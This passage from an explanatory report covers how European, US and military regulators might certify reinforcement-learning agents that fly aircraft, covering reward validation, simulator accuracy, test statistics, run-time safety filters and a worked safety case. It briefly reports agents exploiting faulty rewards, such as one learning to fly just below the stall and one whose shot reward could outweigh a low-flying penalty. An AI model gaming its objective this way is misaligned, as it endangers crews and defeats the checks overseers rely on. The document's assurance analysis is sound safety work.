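These steps were easier to write for supervised learning, where the data exist before training starts. A reinforcement learner produces its own data by flying, and nobody labels each situation with the correct command.

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that the draft covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (software that reasons from explicit logic and knowledge) and Level 3 automation. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the first half of the W now deals with training scenarios as well as data. EASA's announcement does not specify what developers would have to show about a reward or a simulator, but the definition of learning assurance has fairly definite consequences for both.

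In aviation, *validation* checks that a requirement is right, and *verification* checks that the product meets it. It is debatable whether the reward used to train the agent counts as a requirement. A developer could argue that it is only a training tool, which the aircraft never carries, so the regulator should judge the finished agent by how it flies.

That argument is unpersuasive because tests can't cover every situation, and an error in the reward may lead to behaviour that no test includes. Koopman and Zammit-Mangion's A320 agent, which learned to fly just below the stall, could have passed a test that checked only for stalls. A faulty reward is also an error in the learning process, and learning assurance requires developers to find such errors.

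A regulator could reasonably ask developers to match each safety requirement to a reward term or a safeguard, and then to calculate some trade-offs. A reviewer can use these calculations to find problems before the agent flies. For PHANG-MAN, they would have shown that the reward for a well-aimed shot at 1,100 feet could exceed the penalty for flying low.

Pilots could check the parts of the reward that are hard to calculate. Developers could show them pairs of simulated flights and ask which flight they would rather have been on. If pilots regularly chose the one with the lower return, the reward would be wrong, even if the agent had learned it well.

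A simulator may both train the agent and test it, and a regulator should treat these uses differently. EASA requires developers to qualify the training environment only if they rely on it as evidence. A crude training simulator may be acceptable if independent tests show that the agent flies well, but a simulator used for those tests needs much stronger evidence of its accuracy, because its errors become errors in the safety case.

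*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful parallel from air traffic control. It proposes a way to assure a simulator of British airspace in which AI controllers train and take tests. The team works at the Alan Turing Institute and at NATS, which runs much of Britain's air traffic control. For a fighter, the equivalent work would compare the simulator with flight recordings across the whole operational design domain, including the high angles of attack that pilots seldom reach but an agent might.

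**Generalisation.** EASA's requirement for a numerical bound also becomes harder to meet. If a network gets a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ independent test examples wrong, a standard result gives the following limit on its true error rate $p$, with confidence $1-\delta$:

$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A measured error of 2% on 10,000 independent test pictures supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that the true error is at most about 3.2%. An agent that makes fifty decisions a second collects 30,000 observations in a ten-minute flight, but each observation depends on the one before, so the flight is closer to one independent example than to 30,000.

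Reusing test data is also a problem because an agent's commands determine where the aircraft goes next. A retrained agent may fly into situations that the old test flights never reached, whereas retraining a network that processes runway pictures doesn't change the pictures. Developers need new flights for each version of an agent, at least in the simulator.

**Exploration.** EASA's guidance keeps training separate from use in flight, and the aircraft carries a fixed network. Random exploration therefore stays in the simulator, and the controller that kept learning aboard the Citation II would not qualify. The regulator needs to know whether exploration covered the whole operational design domain. Developers could report how often training visited each combination of height, speed and attitude. These counts would show where the agent lacks experience because every training flight ended at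 the first breach.

**Run-time monitoring.** *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two forms of oversight in EASA's proposal for Level 3. In *remote oversight*, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In *delegated oversight*, an independent system replaces the human monitor. Delegated oversight resembles run-time assurance, but it requires more than the safeguards on today's aircraft provide. A barrier filter checks a few written limits, whereas a safety pilot might also notice jerky controls, a drift towards jet wash or an opponent behaving oddly. A regulator who held the safeguard to a human's standard would want its designers to explain how they had covered those dangers.

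### Rules on the way in Europe

The concept papers are preparation for binding rules. In November 2025, EASA published a rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and models trained by supervised learning or by unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA planned to add reinforcement learning later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. A second proposal would then apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

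EASA took comments on the first proposal for three months. In September 2026 EASA had still not adopted it and was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation, as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Even if adopted unchanged, the proposal would not cover an agent trained by reinforcement learning. For now, the developers of such an agent would have to negotiate special conditions with EASA, using the concept papers as a guide.

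EASA's worked examples also show that flight agents are very different from the systems it usually considers. The aircraft applications in its 2024 concept paper are visual landing guidance, a tool that suggests radio frequencies, automatic taxiing and a virtual assistant for a pilot. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to go to systems that alert pilots to a danger but leave the flying to them, starting with runway-overrun warnings and followed by traffic detection.

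### The FAA's route through real projects

The FAA works through individual applications and expects general standards to follow, whereas EASA writes general guidance before considering applications. In its 2024 AI safety roadmap, the FAA tells developers to use existing aviation processes wherever they still work, to start with functions that can do little harm, and to gain early experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

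The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Initial approvals will go to frozen models, which can include those trained by reinforcement learning. PHANG-MAN's networks stopped changing once training ended, so they would count as learned, but they would be far too safety-critical for a first application.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe in detail how Collins Aerospace, where one of them works, replaced a demanding calculation of the best cruising altitude with a small neural network. Collins deliberately chose a level D function. The network only makes recommendations, and the pilot decides whether to follow them. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, its training data and process, and its test results. The company and the FAA then agreed how this evidence could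 satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved *issue paper*, a document that settles a new certification question for a particular project.

The same route could suit a flight agent that suggested manoeuvres to a pilot without flying them. It would give a regulator practice in judging rewards and simulators at low risk. But a good record as an adviser would be weak evidence that the agent could fly safely itself. The pilot would ignore its worst suggestions, so the record would contain few of the situations they would have led to.

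Both regulators look to industry for a common standard. A joint committee of SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe is writing one, to be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In 2021 the committee concluded that aviation's traditional methods are not sufficient on their own for machine learning. In workshop slides from June, ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the planned publication date as the end of 2026.

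A published standard could give developers of learned systems an agreed set of activities that European and American regulators might recognise, as DO-178C does for conventional software. Developers of a flight agent will need to check whether the first edition covers reinforcement learning. Even if it does, following a process standard can only show how carefully they built the agent. They would still have to show how often it fails.

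### Approval for military aircraft

EASA's rules and the EU's AI Act don't apply to military aircraft, and the US Air Force approves its own. Its engineers check a design against the airworthiness criteria in MIL-HDBK-516. Where the design falls short, they assess the remaining risk by its severity and likelihood, and an official has to accept or reject it, with greater risks going to more senior officials.

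This system gives the military more freedom than a civil regulator has. For a valuable test, an official can accept a risk that nobody would accept for an airline. The approval can also cover a few flights, within a restricted envelope and under named conditions, instead of a type of aircraft for its whole life. That flexibility made the X-62A flights possible before anyone could certify the agents.

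Col. Valpiani remarked in 2024 that neither civil nor military authorities had a pathway for certifying such agents. At the time, EASA had only recently issued its guidance for Levels 1 and 2, and the FAA had not published its roadmap. Civil guidance has since grown a great deal. Military progress has mainly been in flying the agents. Saab obtained a permit to fly Centaur on its standard fighter, and the US Air Force has moved from one experimental jet to modified F-16s, but none of the announcements describes a certificate for the agent itself.

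An air force that wants to put agents into service will have to choose between strong safeguards and the agents' full performance, a choice that test teams could avoid. The X-62A team could change agents quickly because permission to fly depended on the restrictions around them. Removing those restrictions would make the agent's own reliability matter more, and each retrained version would then need new evidence. Keeping them would sometimes stop the agent from fighting as well as it could.

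### A safety case for one agent

A safety case has to connect each piece of evidence to a claim, because a list of completed activities does not by itself explain why an agent is safe. The University of York's AMLAS method, published in 2021, provides patterns for doing this with machine-learning components. Its stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, training, verification and installation. At each stage, developers state a claim, give the evidence and explain why it supports the claim. If it doesn't, they revise the earlier work.

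Researchers have adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning and demonstrated the adapted method on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding. A safety case for an aircraft would have the same general form but need far stronger evidence, because a small ground vehicle can stop when something goes wrong.

For example, an agent might fly practice intercepts in a two-seat jet, with a pilot on board, against another piloted aircraft. It must stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from the other aircraft, and an independent filter enforces both limits. The top claim might be that *within its operational design domain, the agent causes a catastrophic accident less than once in a billion flight hours*. An air force might accept a higher accident rate, but the argument would have the same parts.

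| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the ways the agent could cause serious harm | Systems-theoretic analysis, reviewed by pilots from both aircraft | A danger nobody listed, such as a legal but startling manoeuvre |
| The training objective rewards what the requirements ask for | Each requirement matched to a reward term or safeguard, calculated trade-offs, pilots' comparisons of flights | Loopholes that appear only after more training |
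| The agent needs the filter less than once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 simulated hours without an intervention, searches for failures, comparisons with real flights | Situations the simulator gets wrong |
| The filter fails less than once in 100,000 interventions | Level A software evidence, proof of the barrier condition, flight tests | Differences between the filter's equations and the aircraft |
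| The agent's errors and the filter's failures have separate causes | Separate sensors, separate aircraft models, a search for shared causes | A shared assumption that nobody noticed |
| The filter's own manoeuvres do not injure the pilot | Limits on g-load and how fast it builds, flight tests | A pilot who has not braced |
| The evidence still applies after a change | Strict control of versions, repeated tests for each new network | Pressure to update the agent quickly |

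The case gives the pilot some credit for the altitude limit but none for preventing a collision in a close pass.

The weakest link is probably the claim that the agent and the filter fail for separate reasons. Let $\lambda$ be the number of times per hour that the agent needs the filter, and $q$ the chance that the filter fails for reasons of its own. Let $c$ be the fraction of the agent's errors in which the same cause also defeats the filter. The accident rate is then about

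$$P \approx \lambda\,(q + c)$$

If $\lambda$ is one in 10,000, $q$ is one in 100,000 and $c$ is zero, $P$ is one in a billion. If $c$ is one in a thousand, meaning that one agent error in a thousand also defeats the filter, $P$ rises to about one in ten million, which is a hundred times too high. Improving the filter's software would hardly reduce $P$, because almost all of the risk comes from $c$.

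The aircraft model is the most likely shared cause of failure in the agent and the filter. Engineers may use the same equations to build the simulator and to calculate the filter's stopping distances. If those equations give the jet too much lift in a hard turn, the agent learns to turn away too late and the filter intervenes too late. Simulated tests miss the error because the simulated jet has the same extra lift, and duplicate sensors and bug-free code don't correct it.

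Testing can't show that $c$ is small enough. If the agent makes one error every 10,000 hours and the developers allow half of the one-in-a-billion limit for shared causes, $c$ would have to be below one in 200,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 600,000 real agent errors in which no shared cause defeated the filter, and the agent would need six billion hours to make that many.

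Developers therefore have to use the design to argue that the agent and filter are unlikely to fail together. Separate teams could build the simulator and the filter from different flight-test data, and the filter could assume a weaker turn than any the aircraft has shown in tests. Testers could then fly the agent in simulators with deliberately wrong lift, weight and delays, and look for cases where the agent and filter both fail. These steps would make a shared failure much less likely, but the estimate of its probability would still rest on engineering judgement. A regulator can reduce how much depends on that judgement by restricting what the agent may do, for example by requiring a wider separation from other aircraft until testers have measured the real jet's hardest turns and compared them with the models in the simulator and filter.
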